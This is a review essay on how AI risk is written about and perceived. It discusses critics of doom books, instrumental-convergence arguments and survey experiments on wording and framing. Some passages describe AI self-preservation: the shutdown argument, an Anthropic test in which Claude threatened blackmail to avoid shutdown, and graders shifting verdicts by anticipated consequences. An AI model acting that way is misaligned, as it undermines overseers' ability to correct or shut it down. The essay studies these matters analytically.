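Heffernan's criticism about responsibility is stronger, since a company in trouble has an obvious interest in blaming its product. But a machine can do something nobody intended while the company remains responsible for it, just as a dog's owner is still to blame when the dog bites a postman. In Capek's *R.U.R.*, which Heffernan reads as an attack on factory owners and their idea of progress, the Robots really do revolt, and the owners still deserve the blame.

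Yudkowsky and Soares also blame the companies, more harshly than many of their critics do. A review in Transformer, a publication about AI, praises them for attacking developers' attitude to risk. Yudkowsky and Soares mock the plan to have AI solve the problem of controlling AI, and say that engineers who respected the problem wouldn't talk that way. The reviewer also quotes an image from late in the book, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. In this image, which includes no machine, the danger comes from the companies' pursuit of money.

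Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, make the point about responsibility without Heffernan's psychological argument. They argue that talking about AI systems as if they could think and decide helps large companies control the debate about regulation. They want people to call the systems products. The word is useful because manufacturers often have to answer for products that failed in ways they never intended. A writer can also name both the company and the system, as in "The company gave the program an account with no spending limit, and the program rented four hundred processors."

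### Sudden disasters and slow ones

In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, Micaela Simeone (2022) criticises the kind of disaster that writers choose. She compares Bostrom with Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who considers talk of superintelligence an irresponsible distraction. She borrows the term "slow violence" from Rob Nixon, who writes about literature and the environment. Nixon uses it for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, often to poor people in distant places, and that few people recognise as violence.

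Bostrom's disasters are sudden. In the passages Simeone quotes, humanity might lose its place as the cleverest thing on Earth "over the course of an hour or two", and an AI that has cooperated for years might strike without warning once it is strong enough. Floridi wants attention for harms that don't happen at a single moment. Simeone's examples include search engines that suggest prejudiced phrases because earlier users typed them. Nobody can say when this harm happened or point to a villain. Nixon writes that such disasters "star nobody", which puts them at a serious disadvantage when they compete for attention with stories about a superintelligence.

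Experiments can test whether stories about superintelligence draw concern away from present harms. Simeone relies instead on a close reading of two philosophers, and she finds several points there that complicate the contrast she draws.

Bostrom himself complains in the afterword to *Superintelligence* that "those inane Terminator pictures are taking a toll". Floridi calls futurology "the curse of the airport bestseller". Both men think that striking pictures of AI make it harder to reason about AI. Simeone also notes that Bostrom's afterword relies on the field's steady, gradual progress and doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is close. Bostrom prefers an openly artificial design to one modelled on the brain because he thinks human nature is too flawed to trust with so much power. This preference seems inconsistent with the accusation that he imagines machines as people.

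The speed of a disaster is also a separate matter from its probability. Floridi calls superintelligence a mere logical possibility and points out that rapid growth can level off. Bostrom replies, in effect, that declining to estimate the probability doesn't remove the uncertainty. Simeone cites the novelist Amitav Ghosh, who argues that realist fiction has trouble with climate change because it pushes improbable events into the background. Omitting spectacular events can therefore distort a picture as much as including them.

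An AI catastrophe could also be slow. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mentions a future in which humanity gradually fades into the background, as kings and nobles did when the modern era began. No machine attacks anyone in that future, and it would be as hard to dramatise as a biased search engine. Alexander also objects to critics who say the real danger is something other than superintelligence. He writes that both dangers could be real, and that evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

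Slow harms lack gripping stories, and Simeone considers whether writers could supply them. Such stories might draw attention to the harms, but they would need a character, and the obvious choice is the algorithm. A story about a bigoted search engine would attribute to a machine the prejudices of the people who typed the searches.

### Whether a capable AI must want anything

Andrew Miller's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Changing Lanes raises the most direct objection to the book's argument. He says its conclusion requires five things to be true: AI develops preferences, these conflict with human interests, they lead the AI to try to remove humanity, it succeeds, and people have no chance to learn from earlier failures. If any one of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, and Miller thinks the first is false.

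The book makes that link in its third chapter, "Learning to Want", which he puts at about 2,500 words, compared with four chapters for the story of Sable. The chapter's main example is a robotaxi driving from city hall to the airport. Developers could train it to follow a fixed list of turns, but a list that works in Toronto would fail in Los Angeles. A better taxi would build an internal map of any city it was in and plan its own route. According to Miller, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system this adaptable must in some sense want to arrive, and that this first want will lead to others.

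Miller sees no reason to accept the conclusion. The taxi finds a way round a closed road and a chess program defends its queen, he argues, because each is designed to produce that output from that input. If one of these is a "preference" and the other is mere calculation, the book needs to explain the difference. Without real preferences, he says, a system wouldn't care about being shut down and wouldn't plan around human interference. In the parable that opens his review, an adventurer raises the same doubt by telling a gloomy sage that a key opens a lock without wanting to.

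A key is a convenient example because it can't try another door when the lock is jammed. The chess program is a better comparison, but it counts against part of Miller's own conclusion. Stockfish has no wants in his sense, yet it plans throughout the game around an opponent's attempts to interfere.

#### How different goals lead to the same means

Yudkowsky and Soares need to argue, without relying on human psychology, that an AI's goal would lead it into conflict with people. *Instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals favour similar means, is meant to supply that argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom later named it.

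A program that forecasts rain, one that makes paperclips and one that looks for a cure for malaria have unrelated goals. But each would probably make more progress with more computing power and money, and none would achieve its goal if someone switched it off or replaced that goal. A program that chooses its actions by their results therefore has a reason to acquire resources and stay switched on, even if it doesn't fear death or like power. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Simeone reports that Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue that a superintelligence would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit.

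A small calculation shows where the convergence comes from. Suppose a machine must choose between two doors. Behind the first is a single outcome, in which the machine is off. Behind the second are nine other outcomes, and the machine can pick any of them. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the machine's favourite, and the machine always chooses the door that leads to its favourite, it will avoid being switched off 90% of the time. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the figure is 99%. Staying on isn't the machine's goal, but it is necessary for most of the outcomes the machine could have favoured.

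The calculation also relies on assumptions that may not hold. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they might succeed in making "off when asked" the outcome the machine prefers. The machine has to know what each option leads to. Opposing people usually has drawbacks, and a machine whose goal is one cup of coffee has little to gain from a second data centre. Finally, the reasoning explains why resources are useful, but showing that a machine would get them in ways that kill people takes further argument.

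The review in Transformer presses that last point, arguing that humans keep monkeys around even though eliminating them might serve human aims better, and that the book doesn't explain why a superintelligence would treat people differently. A reader replied under the review that more than half of primate species are endangered, mostly as a side effect of people wanting timber and farmland. The reply makes the case for instrumental convergence without assuming hostility, since a logging company can endanger monkeys without wanting to harm them. It also leaves some room for hope, because people have protected some of them.

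Instrumental convergence doesn't fully answer Miller. It explains what a system would do if it steered towards some outcome across many situations, but he doubts that training produces such systems. The chess program supports his side. Stockfish defends its queen but does nothing to stop anyone unplugging the computer, because its calculations cover only the board. The taxi's map likewise includes closed roads but not the office where someone could cancel the trip. The book's argument depends on a system whose picture of the world includes its own operators, and which keeps the same goal when the task changes. Whether such a system "genuinely" wants anything matters much less, and on that point Miller demands more than the argument requires.

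#### Miller's second thoughts

Miller reposted his review in 2026 with a note about new evidence. He describes a report in which the AI company Anthropic had its models grade transcripts. When the instructions said that a negative judgment would lead to the author's "punishment", the models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time. Positive judgments fell to 3% when the testers repeated the task, with the models having no memory of the first round, and said that positive judgments would lead to punishment.

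The transcripts were the same in both rounds, so the quality of the work can't explain the difference. Miller concludes that these models, at least, are "steering by anticipated consequences". He calls this a gesture towards a goal but not yet a goal, and says he has changed his view as a result.

That seems about right, since the models' answers reversed when the consequence did, as an observer would expect from goal-directed behaviour. But we can't tell from the result which goal the models had. They might have been steering away from punishment, or they might have learned from human writing that decent graders are lenient when a lot is at stake. The test as Miller describes it also doesn't show whether the models would protect this tendency against attempts to train it away, and the later steps in the book's argument depend on that. The models' apparent aim, sparing somebody else from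 harm, is also very different from Sable's.

### What reviewers made of the stories

Miller's doubts about machines wanting things are unusual. Other reviewers often criticized the stories in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but rarely for making the machine seem too human.

Alexander thought the parables about goals did a remarkably good job. He describes the series about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight all day. In later versions, it replaces them with artificial partners, then comes to prefer meaningless strings of letters, and finally prefers angry partners. Each version is further from what Mink's makers would have guessed and from what a human would want.

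He liked Sable much less and called its story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He objected mainly to the invented technique that lets Sable become much cleverer overnight by running on more chips, which struck him as a device for making the plot match the future Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Every later twist, from the stolen cryptocurrency to the lovestruck users, gives readers another chance to stop believing the story. He prefers the duller path of *AI 2027*, where companies hand over control because it makes economic sense, but he helped write that scenario, so he is not a neutral judge. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet.

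In *The end is nigh*, published in the *Spectator*, Ball (2025) compared the parables to a school play about road safety and the scenario to third-rate science fiction. He also noticed a pattern in the parables, in which sceptics scoff at a wiser, more worried character and die horribly soon afterwards. This is a fair complaint about parables in general, because the author decides who turns out to be right. Miller's parable has the same weakness in reverse, since he wrote both the adventurer who asks sensible questions and the sage who has no answers.

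The reviewer for Transformer found the parables "often effective" but too showy, and the prose so painful that a short book felt endless. The reviewer also acknowledged that other critics had called the book extremely readable. Professional reviewers read to judge a book's craft and argument, so their verdicts are weak evidence about what other readers came to believe about machines.

Alexander offers one anecdote about other readers. About fifteen years before the review, Yudkowsky began publishing a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction about a boy wizard who thinks like a scientist. Alexander says that hundreds of thousands of people read it. He says he still meets students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who work on AI safety and publicly credit their supervisors for their interest in the field, but privately admit that the fan fiction drew them to it. This evidence depends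 on the students being right about their own motives.

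## Experiments on human-like wording

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like wording changes what readers believe about AI by giving people the same articles in a human-like version and a plain one. On most questions, the wording made little or no difference to how readers' views changed. This counts against the usual assumption among critics of human-like wording that it affects readers' beliefs, though the evidence is weaker for language models, the systems behind chatbots, than the overall result suggests.

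### The same articles in two versions

Hou and colleagues recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 and kept 815 after a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and answered more questions. The task took 38 minutes on average.

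Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of a technology. Two read about language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon. For each technology, one group read a human-like version and the other a plain one. Hou and colleagues varied the verbs and whether the machine acts or people use it. In the human-like version of one article, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them".

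The plain versions still contained some comparisons with people. After reading either version of the language-model article, readers were asked how good a new model's responses were on hard tests, and the correct answer was "PhD students". The plain text on recommendation systems still raised the possibility that software could identify your preferences better than people who know you. The experiment therefore compared larger and smaller amounts of human-like wording, which is probably realistic, since few articles about AI avoid such comparisons completely.

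The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues turned the answers into thirteen measures and compared how much each one changed between the two versions.

Hou and colleagues asked participants to rate AI's effect on society before and after reading a text. Before reading, the group assigned the human-like text on language models already gave ratings 0.36 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the group assigned the plain text. Ratings then rose by 0.13 points in both groups. If Hou and colleagues had asked only afterwards, they might have attributed the existing gap to the wording.

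### Little difference on most questions

An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, so it can support the claim of no effect. They treated values above 3 as moderate evidence, values above 10 as strong evidence, and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

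The table gives the Bayes factors in favour of no effect for five of the thirteen measures.

| Measure | Both technologies | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's responsibility for harm | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Whether safety testing works | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| AI matching human teachers | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 |

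When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures. The result was inconclusive for the thirteenth, on whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years.

The results were less clear for the language-model texts, where only seven of the thirteen measures favoured no effect and the other six were inconclusive. Those six included loss of control and the AI's own responsibility, the two measures closest to a sense of machine agency. Relative to where they started, readers of the human-like text ended up 0.12 points more worried about loss of control than readers of the plain text. Critics would expect a difference in that direction, but one of that size could easily be due to chance. For recommendation systems, the difference was half as large and in the opposite direction, so the two nearly cancel out in the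 combined figure. The language-model result is more useful than the combined figure for judging warnings about superintelligence, because those warnings have much more in common with an article on language models than with one on Netflix's suggestions.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. For the five-point questions, Hou and colleagues compared "no effect" with a hypothesis under which about half of all effects would be larger than a third of a point, which is a lot to expect from a change of verbs. When they halved the predicted effects, the number of measures favouring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. No measure switched to favouring an effect, and a small predicted effect is always harder to distinguish from zero. But the experiment is much better at ruling out large effects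 of wording than small ones. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could still matter if millions of people read the same kind of wording.

### The group that read about catastrophe

A fifth group of 97 people read texts about the dangers of AI. Hou and colleagues wanted to check that half an hour of reading could change people's views at all, because if it couldn't, the lack of a wording effect would mean very little. The texts were an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down.

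These texts did change people's views. The group's rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change), and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of about 37). The results for loss of control and the AI's own responsibility were unclear.

For this group, Hou and colleagues compared only the answers before and after reading. This is a problem for the questions on loss of control, which changed in between. They first asked people whether they agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. After the reading, they used bolder statements, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, presumably because bolder statements are harder to accept.

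| Group | Loss of control | Confidence in testing | AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Catastrophic risk | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Agreement fell least among people who had read about catastrophe. Compared with the other groups, they seem to have become more worried about losing control, but the before-and-after test could not detect this because its baseline was no change. This is only a reasonable suspicion, since Hou and colleagues did not test the difference between groups, and the gap with readers of the human-like text on language models is only 0.15 points. The results on testing and society are more reliable. The questions about testing changed too,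 but the other four groups moved up on them while this one moved down, and the question about society stayed the same throughout.

Reading barely changed how participants assigned responsibility. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI from most to least responsible for a series of mishaps, and in every group the AI came last on average, both before and after reading. Even people who had just read about an AI attempting blackmail mostly ranked the humans as more responsible. They may well have thought that Claude was scheming, but the rankings might not show it, because the questions were about cases such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, where readers have little reason to suspect a plot.

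Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its wording. This is plausible, but the fifth group's results don't establish it, because the texts that group read were full of human-like wording that Hou and colleagues left unchanged. Anthropic's account describes models that "intentionally choose harmful actions" and has a machine as its main character. To separate the effects of substance and wording, a researcher would need a second group to read the same warnings without the human-like wording.

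#### Did readers start writing differently?

Participants also described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, both before and after reading. A language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions, and the researchers checked 100 of its counts by hand. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people in the catastrophic-risk group used more such phrases after reading.

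The Bayes factor for this increase is 2.671. By the study's standard, strong evidence starts at 10 and anything below 3 is inconclusive, so the data weakly suggest an increase but do not establish one. The two pictures also differed, and the second may simply have been easier to describe in human terms.

Even a clear increase in human-like wording would be hard to interpret. The counting instructions treated "The model answers the question" as human-like and "The model outputs an answer" as less so, but almost anyone describing a chat would write the first sentence, whatever they believe about machines. The human-like and plain texts on language models led to no difference in people's own writing, and the evidence for no effect was strong, with a Bayes factor of about 18.

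### Trust in products

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) also found little effect before Hou and colleagues did. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, they wrote a human-like and a plain version of short pitches for sixteen invented products, including a legal adviser, a self-driving truck and an app for sorting email. They then showed 954 people eight pairs of similar products, with one product in each pair described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. When choosing which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the human-like version 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or roughly 51% to 49%, a difference well within what chance would produce.

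In the first of two studies, people chose descriptions with verbs of thinking, such as "know" and "decide", 56.5% of the time, but those verbs appeared only in pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second study, Inie and colleagues used them for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the advantage disappeared. For recommendation systems and assistants, people still chose a different kind of human-like wording about 55% of the time. The product seems to have mattered more than the type of verb. For drones, people in the first study preferred the plain version.

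The forced choice limits what the experiment can show about trust. Many participants said they trusted neither product and had picked the less dangerous one, so a preference for a driverless lorry over a driverless bus could easily hide any effect of the verbs.

Some of the most useful results came from participants who misunderstood the plain versions. One trusted the email assistant "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was one, because the pitch had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". Another preferred a legal product because they thought it didn't use neural networks, but the plain version had only renamed them "weighted networks". Hou's experiment excluded 38 of the 200 readers of the plain text on language models, compared with 25 readers of the human-like text. The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the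 plain text being harder to follow. Three of the four people who ran the product experiment, Inie, Zukerman and Bender, later recommended replacing human-like terms throughout writing on AI. They can still defend that advice on grounds of accuracy, but writers who follow it need to check that readers know what the new terms refer to.

Labels have a similarly patchy effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI that helps people drive. The two groups blamed the AI almost equally when something went wrong (3.50 and 3.52 out of 5), although the researchers had expected the "trustworthy" group to blame it less. Ratings of whether the AI was accountable were nearly as close.

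However, the "trustworthy" group was more likely to agree that such systems "care about our well-being". Dorsch and Deroy tested eight such statements, so one could appear significant by chance, but this result (p = 0.003) survives a standard correction for that. These participants seem to have seen more of a mind in the machine without changing whom they blamed. But the guidelines had told them that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so, as Dorsch and Deroy point out, they may have been repeating what they had just read.

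If human-like wording does increase trust, it could make people less worried about AI, which is the opposite of what critics of the doom books have in mind. Human-like design in AI systems can have a similar effect. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use versions of a financial adviser with different human-like features, which indirectly lowered the risk people perceived by raising their trust. The study tested a chatbot's manner rather than journalists' wording, so its result may not apply to news writing. If the same wording reassures some readers and alarms others, its average effect could be near zero even though many individuals have changed their minds.

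### Who gets the credit and the blame

An experiment about art shows the clearest effect of describing an AI differently. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced with AI, for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, the French collective that had selected and printed the image, while a young programmer whose code the group had apparently reused got nothing. Christie's had advertised the portrait as the creation of an algorithm. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such descriptions affect which people get the credit. Almost 600 people took part, according to the Max Planck Society's *When artificial intelligence creates art*.

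In the first of two studies by Epstein and colleagues, everyone read the same story about an AI artwork. People who saw the AI as more human-like gave it more responsibility, with an average rating of 4.75 against 3.03 for the rest. This difference could simply reflect the kind of person who sees minds in machines, so in the second study the researchers told some people about an artist who used an AI as a tool, and others about an AI that was itself an artist.

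People who read about the AI artist rated it as more human-like and assigned it more responsibility. Both differences were about 0.3 of a standard deviation, judging by the reported test results. An effect of that size would probably have shown up in Hou's combined sample of 718 people, so a small sample is unlikely to explain why the two experiments had different results.

When participants gave the machine a share of the responsibility, they assigned less to the artist who had used the AI and more to the technologist who had built the learning algorithm. The same shift occurred when they divided $400,000 in prize money or fines. Treating the machine as an agent moved responsibility from one person to another, whereas critics often warn that it lets people escape responsibility. In the case of the weather company, describing the program as an agent might help the employee who left it running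 over the weekend and hurt the developers who made it.

Epstein and colleagues changed more than the wording, though. The AI artist acted independently, while the tool did what a person made it do, so readers learned different facts about who had done what. Epstein and colleagues say they can't tell whether the behaviour or the language caused the effect. Hou and colleagues kept the facts as constant as they could and found much less of an effect. Together, the experiments suggest that readers respond more to what a machine does in a text than to the verbs a writer uses for it. Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes gives some reason to expect this, since viewers saw the shapes as people without reading any description of them.

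A more recent experiment also shows how much the described behaviour matters. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who gives an AI a harmless goal. The AI chooses a harmful way to reach it, and people lose money. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the harm. Of the reasons they gave, 26% concerned intent or foresight and 20% concerned the AI's autonomy. The AI ranked last for blame in Hou's experiment, but there it mostly made mistakes or did as a user asked. Hou's participants could also blame a developer, while this experiment offered only the user and the AI.

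The story about the lost money had no plainly worded version, so it can't show whether wording contributed. It does show that ordinary readers will bring up a machine's intentions when a text describes a machine that picks its own methods, as the scenarios about Sable and Agent-4 do.

Research on blame for automated cars is less consistent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that people in one experiment blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made a mistake, while people in another blamed automated drivers more. People may also separate blame from payment. In a further survey, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm a machine had caused, but expected developers to pay more.

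### What the experiments leave out

None of the experiments that varied only the wording asked readers directly whether a machine meant to do what it did. Hou's questions about losing control come close, but people could agree that they might be unable to stop an AI without believing that it intended anything. Rankings of the AI's responsibility don't show this either, because a person may blame a faulty brake for an accident without thinking the brake meant to cause it. Epstein and colleagues measured how human-like the AI seemed, but they combined four questions into a single score. The wording in Hou's texts might therefore have changed readers' sense of machine agency without affecting any of the thirteen measures.

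The experiments also lasted less than an hour, and their participants were already familiar with AI. In Hou's sample, 89% had used a chatbot, and most had probably read for years about what AI "thinks" and "wants", so seven pages with or without such language may have had little effect. Freire and colleagues call for long-term research on this kind of framing for much the same reason. Researchers could alter the wording of the AI news that volunteers read every day for several months, although keeping the facts the same for that long would take a lot of work.

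Machine characters also make wording experiments difficult, because changing the wording can change the plot. Hou's neutral articles have no machine with a name, a secret and a reason for keeping it, so an editor can change "how they think" to "the mechanisms behind them" and leave the article intact. Removing Sable's thoughts from the scene with the Riemann hypothesis would also remove the secret plan.

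A short text like the report on the weather company's program would be easier to test. Researchers could compare the "hungry for power" wording with the sentence about training, and ask readers about the program's intent and what it would do if the supplier closed the account. A reader who believes the program wants processors should expect it to look for another supplier. One who agrees that it was hungry for power, but expects it to keep sending the same failed request until Monday, has probably only accepted a figure of speech.

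## Experiments on stories and vivid examples

Reading about an AI danger usually makes people more worried, at least for a few minutes afterward. Several experiments have tested this by changing what a text describes, such as its victims or its ending, instead of only its verbs. The increases in worry are mostly small, and hardly any of the researchers asked whether readers thought the machine had purposes of its own.

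### One victim or many

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues gave short stories about AI harms to 1,794 people in the United States, the UK and Australia. The harms included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. For each harm, one version followed a single victim and the other used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them for consistency. Each person read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

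Concern rose after both kinds of story, and it rose more after the stories about one victim. The extra rise was only 0.06 points on the concern scale (p = 0.016), with an uncertainty range from nearly zero to about 0.11. The general rise is harder to interpret because everyone read about an AI harm, and people who answer the same questions before and after a worrying story may guess what the researchers expect. Such guessing can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, since both had the same reason to guess.

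The team also measured how vivid people found each story and how much control they felt there was over the risk. Vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06-point effect, and perceived control for almost none of it. The remaining 0.02 could easily be chance, so Ward and colleagues conclude that vividness fully explains the effect. (One caption calls the victim stories less vivid, which contradicts the text and is probably a slip.) The design doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the researchers assigned stories at random but could not assign vividness. Readers may have called a story vivid because it alarmed them.

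In their experiments on rescues, Jenni and Loewenstein had found that describing a victim with a name, a photograph and a worried wife made little difference. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jenni and Loewenstein's first study had 85 raters and could easily have missed an effect as small as Ward's. Ward's stories also differed in more than detail, since one version had a single victim and the other had many.

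The extra concern probably came from the victim, not the machine. Both versions of a story described the same harm, and most of the harms don't require a machine with a purpose. A biased facial recognition system misidentifies people without any intent to harm them, and people make deepfakes of each other. The chatbot may be an exception, because a story about one person it harmed probably has to report what it said, which would make it more of a character than statistics would. Ward and colleagues don't report asking whether the machine meant any harm, so they can't rule this out.

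The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. The severity of the harm may have mattered more than the fictional setting, since a nerve agent is deadlier than a fake video. The experiment used at least eight stories, so no more than about 225 people on average read each one, which is a small sample for ranking them.

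A warning about extinction is very different from these stories, because extinction would have billions of victims and hasn't happened. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but still recommend vividness. They think the idea of AIs that earn money and rent hardware until they have a "population" of billions would be more potent than a familiar thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. Their experiment tested neither example, and neither contains a victim. The AI population example gives the machines more agency, and "population" is a word for living things. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post doubted that the result applies to extinction, because making such risks specific seems to backfire.

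### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

If stories about catastrophe raise concern, they might also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Simeone made a version of this complaint when she compared Bostrom's sudden disasters with slow ones that have no villain. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third 4,800 Americans.

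Three groups in each experiment read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. These texts are much shorter than the story of Sable, and too short to develop a character.

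The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
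| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about present harms too. The exception is the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly misses significance after the adjustment and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The adjustment is reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck even if no headline had any effect.

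This is good evidence that people don't simply trade concern about present harms for concern about existential ones. It is weaker evidence about public debate, where the critics expect the distraction to cause harm, because editors have limited front-page space and must choose between dangers that a survey participant can rate highly together. The participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, so most of them were unlikely to forget about bias in the first place.

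### Arguments without a story

Plain arguments also shift opinion a little, though not always in the direction the writer wants. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts, 2024) describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, said how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

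In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimate, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, while 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Estimates rose on the whole when AI Impacts removed the counterarguments printed under each argument. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate was 24%, and the average increase was about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points.

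One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Two real arguments did worse than it at raising readers' estimates of the chance of disaster, and the dummy ranked third for being compelling. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One commenter suggested this may have been because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, which might reassure a reader who had started at 24%.

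AI Impacts also compared arguments that depend on a machine's agency with arguments that don't. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about "bad new agents" were less effective, including a second-species argument similar to Russell's gorilla problem. This ranking is surprising because the usual view of AI fiction implies that a hostile new mind should be the most frightening part of the message.

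The order may also be due to chance. Five hundred people were divided among eleven arguments, so each argument had about 45 readers. Perhaps nine of those raised their estimates, so two or three people could change the order. AI Impacts calls the work "a small and scrappy poll", and some answers are hard to understand. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

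The counterarguments had a much clearer effect than the choice of argument. Nobody has shown that they would have the same effect on readers of a scenario, but the possibility matters because stories rarely include them. The narrator of *AI 2027* doesn't explain after the committee's vote why Agent-4 might have been harmless. Books usually include an objection in order to answer it, but the polls never tested an argument followed by an objection and a reply.

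### Fearful and hopeful articles

The same basic warning can also have different effects depending on how it ends. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, Johanna divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

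The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the fearful article's readers rated existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect.

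Policy preferences followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the three did not differ significantly. Readers of the hopeful article had more faith that regulation would work, which is a sensible reason to support it. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

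The most frightened group in this comparison did not show the strongest support for a regulator, although critics assume that more belief in a risk leads to more support for rules. This may help explain why Kokotajlo's team followed *AI 2027*, where the race ending kills almost everyone, with a story about an international agreement that works. Readers who have seen how a policy could succeed may support it more than readers who have only seen what happens without it.

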